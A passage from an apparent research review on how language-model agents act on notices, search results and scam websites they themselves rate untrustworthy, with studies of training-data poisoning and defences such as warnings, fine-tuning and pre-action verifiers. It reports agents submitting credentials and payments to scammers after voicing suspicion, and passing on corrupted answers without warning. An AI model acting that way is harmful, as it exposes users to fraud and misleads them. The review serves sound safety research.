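| Claude Sonnet 4.5, disease | 97% | 2.3% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4, disease | 20% | Not available | 61% | 69% | 76% |

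Pradhan and Goley conclude that models credit fabricated statistics almost as much as valid ones, but the retention results support a milder conclusion. An analyst who gave an impossible interval had almost no more influence than one who gave no statistics. The models therefore seem to have discounted the number but not the analyst, which may be too generous because the analyst could have invented the whole analysis.

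The disease results are much stronger evidence that the two Claude models failed to use a correct judgement. They nearly always found the flaw when asked to review the claim, yet in the chat the impossible correlation gave the analyst more influence than the valid one. A correlation of 0.97 looks excellent to anyone who does not check it. GPT-5.4 usually missed this flaw even in the claim alone, so its result shows poor detection rather than the same failure.

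The comparison is somewhat unequal because only the review prompt included an instruction to look for statistical problems. Under that prompt, the models also criticised every valid claim. But the chat prompt is closer to ordinary use, since users rarely ask an assistant to audit each source.

Sometimes a model noticed the flaw in the chat and followed the analyst anyway. In one case, the analyst put retention at 49%, while the other sources put it at about 82%. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the analyst's narrow interval was "suspicious", then gave the analysis "significant weight" and settled on 52% to 55%. In the retention chats where the Claude models questioned the statistic in their reasoning, they still endorsed the source in that reasoning 48% to 77% of the time.

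More often, the reasoning never mentioned the flaw. Pradhan and Goley trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal values as input, on two open models. When the models read a claim alone, the probes could separate valid from impossible statistics with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. When the models read the full chat, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The probes might have missed a more complex signal, but the simplest explanation is that the models did not compute whether the statistic was possible. If so, a correct trust judgement can fail to shape an answer because the model does not make that judgement while writing.

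### Advice from sources described as unreliable

Other experiments state in the prompt how far to trust a source, so the model does not have to work it out. Describing a source as an expert increases its influence. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026, *Who Do LLMs Trust?*) told four models that everyone in a group had given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. On reading comprehension questions, the models gave the same wrong answer as the group 36.5% of the time when it was described as nine "experts" and 16.0% of the time when it was described as nine other language models.

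Describing a source as unreliable should have the opposite effect, and Bayes' rule gives its size. Suppose a predictor is right with probability r on four-choice questions and otherwise picks one of the wrong options at random. It names option X with probability r if X is correct and (1 − r) ÷ 3 if X is wrong. Hearing "X" should therefore multiply the odds on X by 3r ÷ (1 − r). If the predictor is right 25% of the time, this factor is 1, so the advice should make no difference. If it is right 5% of the time, the factor is 0.16, which would lower a 50% chance to about 14%.

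*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. The table shows how often each model chose the option the predictor had named.

| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Correct change in the odds | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | None | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| 0% | × 0 | 79.1% | 73.2% |
| 5% | × 0.16 | 83.5% | 70.8% |
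| 25% | × 1 | 84.6% | 71.8% |
| 95% | × 57 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

If a predictor is never right, the option it names must be wrong, yet both models chose that option far more often than they did without advice. They moved away from X when the hint was that a professor thinks the answer is *not* X, so they were not simply copying any option in the prompt. But they failed to use the description of the source as a reason to reject its advice.

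How a source was described still had some effect. Advice from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" moved the models much less than advice from the user's dog, but on average it still moved them slightly towards the option it named. A warning on a mock search result also reduced the result's influence without removing it. Guo and colleagues used very small models so that they could run each question hundreds of times, and larger models may do better.

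Results from other models vary widely. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often a wrong cue led models from four families to the wrong answer, and how that rate changed with the stated reliability of the cue's source.

| Model | Source described as 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
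| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Claude and Gemma rarely followed a source described as 20% reliable, as a developer would hope. Qwen followed wrong cues about equally often however the source was described. GPT's rates also changed little, but they were low throughout. In the formula, d and t are almost equal for both Qwen and GPT, so neither would gain much from better trust judgements. GPT would do less harm, though, because both of its rates are low.

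All these experiments record a model's answers, so they don't show whether a model that repeats a doubtful figure would also send money on the basis of it. A user has a chance to doubt a wrong answer, but an assistant with access to email or a bank account can act before anyone has read its reasoning.

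## Testing whether models act on information they distrust

A test for the judgement-action gap has to record both what a model says about a piece of information and what the model does with it. Classifier benchmarks record only the judgement, while many tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) record only the action.

### How to run the test

Suppose a developer has an assistant that can submit forms, send payments, message people and add calendar events. The developer replaces these tools with simulated ones, which log each call but do nothing else, and then follows five steps.

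1. Write pairs of notices from invented organisations. One notice in each pair is false, and acting on it would cause a loss. The other is genuine and calls for a harmless action with the same tool.
2. Decide in advance which tool call would count as harmful for each false notice, including the details it must contain.
3. Show the model one notice and ask it to rate the notice's credibility from 1 to 7.
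4. In the same conversation, give the model the tools and a user's request to act on the notice. Record harmful execution for false notices and legitimate execution for genuine ones.
5. Repeat the test in fresh conversations without the rating question.

The most direct measure of the gap between a model's ratings and its actions is how often it still acts on false notices that it gave a low rating. How often it acts on legitimate notices also matters, because a model can do well on one kind of notice and badly on the other. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of paired tasks, 17 models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted, but only 59.1% when they should have held back.

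### Low ratings followed by harmful actions

Kanaan and colleagues ran this test on five models with 196 pairs of notices. Of the false notices, 79 were requests for payments or for credentials such as passwords, and the other 117 were about logistics (schedules, places and procedures). According to one false notice, a fictional bank had locked the user's account after a suspicious transfer. The user then asked the model to submit an account number and a one-time code through the linked form.

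| Model | Harmful execution | Harmful execution when the model's rating was 3 or lower | Harmful execution without the rating question | Legitimate execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 63% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 73% | 91% | 99% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 67% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 27% | 48% | 89% |

Every model acted on some notices it had rated untrustworthy, from 27% of them for Gemini to 99% for Qwen3. These rates are values of d in the earlier harm formula, so better detection alone would barely reduce the harm from Qwen3.

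The models' ratings were still somewhat related to their actions. For four of the models, each extra point of credibility multiplied the odds of acting by 2.3 to 16.9. A factor of 2.3 would raise a 50% chance of acting to about 70%.

The scoring seems reliable, since human annotators agreed with the automatic score on 56 of 60 trials, but it does not distinguish a model that acts silently from one that acts and warns the user. A warning is useful if the user can still delete a wrong calendar entry, but it may come too late if a thief already has the one-time code.

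The results also held for real attacks. The team adapted 104 claims from fact-checking archives and 100 fraudulent text messages, such as one about rescheduling a parcel. The four open-weight models acted on 65% to 99% of the attacks they had rated 3 or lower. Gemini acted on 40% of the low-rated claims but only 4% of the low-rated text messages.

The genuine notices are an imperfect control. In one pair from the team's training data, the false notice told students to resubmit their financial aid application by 5 p.m., while the genuine one announced registration for a volunteer fair. A model might treat these differently because financial aid matters more, whether or not the notice is true. If a model acts on genuine notices at a high rate, that shows it is willing to use its tools, but not that it would act on a genuine financial aid deadline. A stricter test would pair each false deadline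 with a real one.

### Asking for a rating changes the action

When the team left out the rating question, harmful execution rose by an average of 15 percentage points. It rose by 27 points for payment and credential notices and by 7 points for logistics notices, where most of the models were already acting on nearly every one. Most assistants never receive a rating question, so tests that begin with one probably make models look safer than they are in ordinary use.

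The rating question seems to have made two of the models more selective, rather than less willing to act at all. On the real attacks, it lowered Llama's rate of harmful execution from 92% to 78% and Gemma 2 9B's from 94% to 87%. Both models carried out 97.5% of the genuine requests with or without the question.

Asking first had a much larger effect in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026). Twelve models received questions that nobody could reliably answer, such as whether the price of Bitcoin would be higher in 30 days, and could make a prediction, search the web or decline. They made a prediction 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market data. When the prompt first asked whether the answer was knowable, the models answered no for 90% of the questions and then made a prediction on 0.4%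 of those.

The difference may lie in whether the preliminary answer implies a next step. If a model has just called a question unknowable, the obvious next step is to decline to answer. A credibility rating of 2 out of 7 doesn't determine whether the model should refuse, ask the user or go ahead.

*Don't Ask* (2026), a paper on models' ratings of themselves, describes the standard remedy from research on people, which is to add a condition that differs only in whether the measurement is taken. The run without a rating is such a condition, but it cannot show how the model would have rated the notices it acted on.

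In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to judge search results without letting the question affect what the agents did next. They gave the agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant. After each search, they copied the conversation, asked in the copy whether the latest result was useful, and then discarded the copy. The agent continued in the original conversation, which never contained the question.

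The agents called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Stopping would often have worked, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions when the researchers made it answer at that point. On its own, it had answered only one of them.

The copying method would also work for false notices, although wasted searches are a milder problem than a payment to a thief. A researcher could ask for the rating on a copy and make the user's request in the original. The rating would then show what the model says when asked, but the model might never have made that judgement while working on the request.

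### Payment requests and schedule changes

The overall rates in Kanaan and colleagues' test don't show the large difference between the two groups of notices. The table shows harmful execution on notices the model had rated 3 or lower.

| Model | Logistics | Payments and credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 65% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98% | 34% |
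| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 46% | 0% |

Gemini refused every payment and credential request based on a false notice. But it acted on 48% of the false logistics notices, even though it gave them an average rating of only 1.7. Its distrust cannot explain this difference. Kanaan and colleagues suggest that models respond more to recognisable danger in the action than to the credibility of the notice. This seems likely, because developers train models to be careful with passwords and money, while a calendar entry looks harmless. A wrong date can still make someone miss a deadline.

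The two groups also differ in topic and in the kind of loss, so the comparison does not prove that the action caused the difference. Within the logistics group, the four open-weight models' ratings of the notices did not predict which ones they would act on. This is weak evidence that the ratings had no influence, because these models acted on 93% to 99% of the notices, which left almost no variation to predict.

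### Whether the model is only obeying its user

Acting on information can be reasonable even when the model gives it a low rating. A model cannot check whether an invented university has moved a class, and its user has asked it to update the calendar. An assistant that refused every change it couldn't confirm would be of little use. This objection is strongest for the logistics notices, which produced the highest rates of harmful execution.

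To measure the effect of the user's request, the team changed it so that the user forwarded the notice, listed the details an action would need, and asked the model to handle it however it thought best. Across 391 false notices and real attacks, the rate at which models carried out the harmful action fell from about 73% to about 40%. Among those the models had rated 3 or lower, it fell from 67% to 27%.

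The direct request therefore explains much of the gap, though how much varied between models. Harmful execution fell from 28% to 1% for Gemini but only from 77% to 60% for Llama. Legitimate execution fell by a similar proportion, so the models mostly acted less often rather than getting better at choosing when to act.

Before this experiment, the team decided that obedience could not be the whole explanation if at least half of the harmful actions remained. The result, 54%, only just met that standard. The new message also still contained details such as the user's account number and one-time code "in case you need them", which hints at what the user expects. Some of the remaining harmful actions may be obedience to that hint.

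Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, found that models can also correct fewer false claims when the claims are part of a task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of 300 false claims when it saw each one alone, but 10% when they were part of routine writing or analysis tasks. For Qwen3.5-Plus, the rate fell less, from 99% to 80%. The tasks included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments, so the models were partly following instructions when they left claims uncorrected.

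A model may act on a false notice because the user told it to, but that does not make the result acceptable. A user who asks an assistant to unlock their bank account wants to keep their money and does not know that the notice about the account is false. If the model detects that the notice may be false, it can check with the user before acting.

Another experiment tested whether more distrust would lead to fewer harmful actions. The researchers had GPT-4o add signs of a scam to 395 notices, including spelling mistakes, urgent wording and capital letters, without changing the claims or the requested actions. The models' average rating fell by 0.96 points, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. The models still acted on 64.6% of the rewritten notices that they rated 1 or 2.

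However, the models already distrusted the original notices, giving them average ratings between 1.4 and 3.3. The experiment mostly deepened that distrust, and the added distrust did little to stop these models. A drop in rating from 6 to 2 might have had a larger effect.

### Agents on scam websites

An agent can often find signs of fraud on a scam website by reading the page, which weakens the objection that it cannot verify anything. Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, tested four models on 91 such sites. Without privacy guidance, the agents gave the attackers critical personal data, such as card or social security numbers, in 54% to 93% of sessions, depending on the model.

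When a prompt asked the agents to reflect before submitting anything, they still gave up such data in 35.9% of the sessions where they called the site suspicious, compared with 66.1% of those where they voiced no suspicion. The suspicious agents were more restrained, but not nearly enough to protect the user. The comparison doesn't show that voicing suspicion caused the restraint, because the sites they called suspicious may have differed from the others.

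The same agents leaked nothing on ten honest sites. We can infer little from this about how useful they are, because the study counted only data that reached an attacker.

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and measured whether they could complete honest tasks. The team rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and 53 legitimate ones, and gave agents ordinary requests such as booking a rental. Each scam site displayed a clear sign of fraud before the final step. In separate runs, the team asked the agents whether each site was a scam.

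| Model | Took the harmful final step | Identified the scam when asked | Completed the task on a legitimate site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 100% |

The gap persists in recent models. When asked directly, the agents identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them and wrongly called at most 9% of the legitimate sites scams. The question may have made them look for signs they had not considered while working, but in 45% of the runs in which an agent took the harmful step, it had already mentioned a specific risk. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner and then paid it, although the site stated that the deposit would not count towards the rental.

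The deceived agents rarely tried to check whether the site was fraudulent, so an inability to verify does not explain these failures well. Only 13 of the 492 opened a page with terms, reviews, contact details or information about the company after the sign of fraud appeared. When the researchers allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs.

Obedience seems to matter more. Of 354 deceived agents that had expressed a concern, 317 gave the user's request as a reason to continue. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees. But many agents that stopped concluded that the same kind of request did not cover the site's terms. A request to book a rental can be read either way, so obedience alone does not determine what an agent will do.

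Here too, how often agents went ahead depended on the kind of action. They did so in 28% of scams that involved payments, compared with 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. That 2% is far below the rates in Roy and colleagues' study, which may be because the models were newer or because the sites and instructions were different.

### Knowing, spotting and avoiding a risk

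Agents also take risks that don't involve false information. For example, if a user with a nearly full disk asks for more space, the agent might delete files without checking whether they are important. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used 328 such cases to separate three abilities.

| Test | What the model received | Models' pass rates |
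|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A short description of the situation and action, with a question about whether it was risky | Over 98% |
| Identification | The full record of an agent's actions, with the same question | 60.3% to 88.4% |
| Execution | The record up to the point before the risky action, with an instruction to continue | 4.8% to 25.6% |

On average, the models identified the risk in 78% of cases and failed the execution test in 87%, so in at least 65% of cases they failed the test even though they could identify the risk. The gap between identification and execution was no smaller in more capable models, though the newest model in the study dates from early 2025.

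The researchers began with 934 runs by several agents, kept the 524 that a language model had judged risky, and then removed duplicates and filtered the rest by hand. Because an agent had already taken a risky action in every remaining case, the execution rates do not show how often agents act safely in general.

The tests also used different standards. To pass the execution test, a model needed the highest of four safety scores, so even a slight risk counted as a failure. The other two tests contained no safe cases, so a model could have passed both by calling everything risky. The study is good evidence that models can describe a danger and still act unsafely, but the size of the gap between their descriptions and their actions depends heavily on these choices. Genuine pairs, like those for the false notices, would have made the gap easier to interpret.

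*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested agents in simple grid worlds and also found that they often had better information than their actions reflected. It estimated this information from the agents' reports and internal values, but these measurements could not show why any particular action failed.

### When a correct answer hides a changed decision

A direct question can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found both this error and the opposite one in models that had learned false information during training. These models had not called the information untrustworthy, so the experiment tests the related question of whether a direct answer predicts a later decision.

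The researchers trained copies of eight models on repeated false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matched copies on true statements. All the models then played a game called Guess the Capital.

1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. Each city has a code of seven zeros and ones.
2. For each position in the code, the model answers whether the country's capital is among the four cities with a one there.
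3. The seven answers form a new code, and a fixed rule picks the city whose code is closest to it.

The codes of any two cities differ in four places, so one wrong answer cannot change the choice. The table shows four of the models after training on 1,000 statements about each chosen country.

| Model | Chose the false capital on direct questions, after false training | Chose the false capital in the game, after true → false training | Chose the true capital in the game, after true → false training |
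|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

After training on the falsehood, all eight models chose the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. In the game, the same training raised the rate of that choice by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A developer who used only direct questions would greatly overestimate how often the falsehood affected the models' decisions in the game.

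The game's tolerance of mistakes only partly explains the gap. On single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the answer that fit the false one 42.4% of the time, compared with 100% on direct questions. The direct questions resembled the training sentences, while the game's questions covered the same fact in an unfamiliar form. The models may have learned a sentence about Berlin without learning to use it elsewhere. The gap therefore partly reflects how the questions were worded. In addition, the fixed rule makes the final choice, not the model.

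Models also changed some decisions about facts they still answered correctly. With half as many false statements, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so a direct test would not have detected a problem with those facts. Yet those facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of 18 such games for the next smallest. Training had almost erased the smallest model's preference for the true capital for these facts.

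Retraining models to give the right answer did not always make them act on it. In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained models on false statements in place of the true ones, then retrained them on the truth. The models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but they chose it in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing. Models given the same retraining without the earlier falsehoods chose it in 88.4% of games.

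The corrected models chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, so the result does not show that they still acted on the falsehood. They answered "true" about half the time whatever the right answer was, so they seem to have lost the ability to answer the game's questions. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, corrected models still chose the true capital in 82.7% of games.

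The same researchers also used real misinformation about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind over the fires, and police charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on unrelated text. They checked whether it reported more than 50 or more than 100 deliberate-fire charges, either of which would lead to a wrong decision. As training on the false posts continued, the number of replies giving the figure 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The false posts cannot explain all of these errors, because the model trained on unrelated text made 68, while the one trained on corrected posts made 48.

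The arson story was easier to trace to the posts. When asked for summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires, the model described arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers after training on false posts, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after training on unrelated text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other 8.

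The researchers varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts the model had learned this story from. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, led to the false claim in 58% of answers. The model never made the claim when the passages gave the wrong number, 183, but described the charges correctly.

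## Making trust judgements govern actions

To try to stop an assistant from acting on false information, developers can intervene before the model reads it, while the model reads it, during training, or just before an action runs. Early remedies need few resources, but they depend on knowing which sources are bad. Later ones can take the particular action into account, but they may block useful work.

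### Filtering sources before the model reads them

A search tool usually selects the documents whose content best matches the question, regardless of who wrote them. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source. The weights ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research to 0.30 for AI-generated text, with 0.90 for government pages and 0.40 for users' posts. An AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.27, while a government page with a similarity of 0.6 would score 0.54 and rank above it.

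They tested this on ten health questions and 120 documents, including ten planted ones with false or misleading medical claims that closely matched the questions. The system selected five documents per question. Reranking raised the share of relevant documents from 48% to 72%, but planted documents still made up 14 of the 50 selections, down from 16. Their number fell on four questions and rose on two.

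One likely reason is that the system always selects five documents. Weights change the order, but if a topic has too few trusted documents, untrusted ones fill the remaining places. If the Port Ellery rumour were the only result, reranking would still put it first. A filter with a minimum standard would return nothing. That would be safer, because models in the SMeL Test readily repeated a dubious source when they had no other.

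Both methods depend on the system identifying bad sources. The planted documents carried accurate labels such as "AI-generated", and the researchers found that documents with falsely reputable labels were harder to suppress. Misinformation from a hacked official account would get past the weights in the same way. *ReliableRAG* (2026) tests its method with ideal scores, fixed in advance at 10 for Wikipedia and 1 for planted documents, and separately with scores that a model assigns. On the open web, a developer would have only scores like the model's.

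*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores documents by how well they agree with each other, without using source labels. The method turns each document into a list of numbers and estimates its squared distance from an unknown "true" document. For document A, the estimate is half of (AB + AC − BC), where AB is the squared distance between A and B. Suppose AB is 2, and AC and BC are both 10. The estimates are 1 for A, 1 for B and 9 for C. Credibility is one divided by the estimate, so C gets a ninth of the credibility of A or B.

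When these scores were added to the prompts, the accuracy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, rose from 43% to 50% on one set of questions, but Gemma 7B's fell from 27% to 23%. The method fails when most of the documents are unreliable. If A and B are copies of the chlorine rumour and C is the water company's test results, it will rate the rumour as more reliable. Adila and colleagues consider such cases rare in ordinary searches, but a misinformation filter has to handle false stories that many websites have copied.

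### Warnings, examples and reminders

A developer who cannot keep false notices away from a model can prepare the model for them. Kanaan and colleagues tested four messages meant to do this, using the five models and 196 false notices from their main test. A 44-word warning described urgent deadlines, account checks and fees as common tactics in fraud, and advised, "Verify any such claim through an independent official channel before acting." Two longer messages added model-written examples of misleading content, one in the style of a news report and the other addressed to the reader, like the false notices. The fourth message reminded the model of the credibility rating it had just given.

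| Model | No message | Warning | Report-style examples | Direct examples | Reminder of rating | Legitimate execution, without → with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 62% | 63% | 63% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 81% | 82% | 56% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 56% | 57% | 51% | 99% → 92% |
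| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 16% | 11% | 11% | 89% → 48% |

Every column except the last shows harmful execution. The plain warning reduced it significantly for every model except Qwen3, and the examples never reduced it more than the warning did. An unrelated message about as long as the examples did not reduce harmful execution by more than a point, so the reductions came from the content of the warning and the examples.

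The reminder worked far better than the warning on Gemma 2 9B, perhaps because it concerned the specific notice, while the warning gave general advice. Averaged over the five models, the reminder was no better than the warning. It might also block fewer genuine notices, since models should rate those highly, but the main comparison reports how often models acted on genuine notices only for the warning.

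Even a well-chosen example can reduce harmful actions in one model and increase them in another. In a smaller test with twenty notices, Gemma 2 27B acted harmfully in 44% of trials after a warning and 23% after a warning with one hand-written example. Llama 3.1 8B acted harmfully in 20% of trials after the warning and 32% when the example was added. The warning also lowered Llama's rate of correct actions on genuine requests from 79% to 44%.

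Specific information seems to help much more than general advice. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to connect true facts from different screens. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists a hot tub at 40 °C, but according to her client record, she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 50% of such harmful bookings. A sentence telling it to check the screen for anything unsafe lowered that to 28%.

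The rate was 2% when the user's own instruction stated the danger in one sentence, and 18% when the same sentence appeared in the colleague's email. These tasks contain no misinformation, but the results suggest how a developer could pass on a detector's findings. An instruction stating that the water company's results contradict a post should work better than a general warning about rumours or the same correction placed among the search results.

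### Training models to decline

Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on 249 false notices, each paired with a genuine one. The models were trained to carry out the genuine requests, but to take no action on the false ones and say that the message showed signs of being false or a scam. Both notices in a pair called for the same tool, so a model could not do well by refusing every payment. Training changed only a small set of added weights, as with the adapters used for classifiers.

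A control version of each model trained on genuine requests alone. The table shows results on 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests.

| Model and test | Harmful execution: untrained | Control | Trained on both | Legitimate execution: untrained | Control | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
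| Gemma 2 9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

When the models were asked a rating question first, training reduced harmful actions far more than any of the messages did. The attacks were real, while the training notices were written by language models, so the trained models had learned more than the generators' phrasing. However, about three quarters of the training notices were about consumer finance, technology, disaster or health scams. Training and testing also offered the same four tools, so it is unknown how well the protection would carry over to a new one.

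The protection was much weaker without the rating question, even though the training conversations contained no such question. For Llama, it also varied so much between the three training runs that the true effect relative to the control could be zero. Perhaps a model that has just given a low rating is more likely to continue with the refusal it learned, which begins by calling the message suspicious.

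The same tendency may explain why the trained Gemma model completed only 84% of genuine requests after a rating question, compared with 99% without one. A developer with mostly genuine traffic might therefore prefer to leave the question out and accept more harmful actions. Adding the report-style examples to the trained models lowered the harmful rates further, to 13% for Llama and 7% for Gemma, but the models then completed only 76% and 72% of genuine requests.

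In the control, training only on examples of successful requests made both models more willing to act on attacks. Training sets for assistants that use tools should therefore also include cases in which the right response is to do nothing.

### Why better discrimination did not reliably change conduct

The warning and both sets of examples made all five models better at rating genuine notices above false ones, raising AUC by 0.02 to 0.20. Despite its improvement, Qwen3 still acted on at least 97% of the false notices. AUC measures only how well a model orders the notices, so a model can order them all correctly and still act on every one, however low it rates them.

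Ratings and actions can move in opposite directions. In an early version of the study, Gemma 2 27B rated false notices 3.95 out of 7 on average and genuine ones 6.85, but its written advice followed the false notice in 14 of 20 cases. After a message with examples, its advice followed the false notice in only 8 cases, while its average rating of the false notices rose slightly to 4.05. Twenty cases are too few to measure the size of the effect, but a researcher who checked only the ratings would have concluded that the message did nothing.

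More accurate information about a source doesn't supply the missing rule either. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) had seven models decide when to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it, and told them every cost. In some scenarios, they also gave the models the exact probabilities that the partner was reliable. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones.

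Without those probabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action at all three stages in 314 of 324 scenarios, so at least one model can turn evidence into suitable actions when the downsides are explicit. False notices rarely list those downsides. According to *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents may question a corrupted search result, and even mention the correct value, yet still give the user the corrupted answer without a warning.

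Zhang and colleagues' agents kept using a search tool after calling its results useless, so the researchers added a rule to the prompt that the agent should answer after five useless results in a row. Two of the four open models partly followed the rule, and the other two answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Showing three smaller models a running count of their own judgements did not make them use it to decide when to stop.

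Enforcing the rule in code worked. After the fifth useless result, the software forced the agent to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50% to 60% across sources that failed, recovered or worked throughout. The agents' judgements were already accurate enough, and the code made the agents act on them. The rule can still misfire, for instance by ending a search just before the tool recovers.

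### Checking an action before it runs

A verifier applies the same idea to a single action. It examines what the agent proposes to do and can block it. Tang and colleagues built one from the same language model as the agent, which takes advantage of their finding that models identify risks better than they avoid them. Their system works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action but does not run it.
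2. The model rewrites the record of the task as a short, general description.
3. In a separate prompt, the model judges whether the action is risky and, if so, explains why.
4. The agent proposes a safer action, and the check repeats until it passes or reaches a limit.

The general description keeps the verifier from focusing on details. In one case involving financial data, the verifier without the description flagged the date range. With the description, it flagged that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent. In a test on GPT-4o mini, one round of criticism gave most of the benefit.

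The table shows how often agents avoided risk entirely in cases where earlier agents had acted dangerously. The safety prompt gave the agent detailed guidelines but no separate check.

| Model | Plain agent | Safety prompt | Verifier with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
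| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The verifier helped every model, and its advantage over the safety prompt was largest for weaker models. Helpfulness was nearly the same with either one for most models. GPT-4o, for example, scored 1.18 out of 3 with the prompt and 1.15 with the verifier. But the test included only risky cases, so these scores don't show how often the verifier would block a harmless action. A language model also graded the results, and it may have missed some of the same problems as the verifier.

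Zhou and colleagues showed the newer models in the spa-booking study all of a task's pages together and asked whether to proceed. Those with reasoning switched on answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. As agents, the same models carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful tasks. A separate verifier that blocked every task given a "stop" answer would therefore prevent most of the harm, but it would also block roughly one harmless task in eight.

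Zhou and colleagues also paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at the final page and asked whether it should go ahead. When the crucial fact was in an email it had read several screens earlier, it answered "stop" in only 2% to 14% of the harmful tasks. A verifier should therefore receive the notice and any contrary evidence again, rather than rely on what remains in a long conversation.

Some checks need no language model. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes fixed code that inspects an action and its surroundings and blocks the action if it cannot verify it. An agent can usually retry after a mistaken block, but may be unable to reverse a harmful action. Such code could check that a payment goes to an account the user has paid before, but not whether a university had really moved a class. The approach also assumes that the environment is not deceptive, so a defence against fraud should take its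 list of accounts from the user's records and never from the notice.

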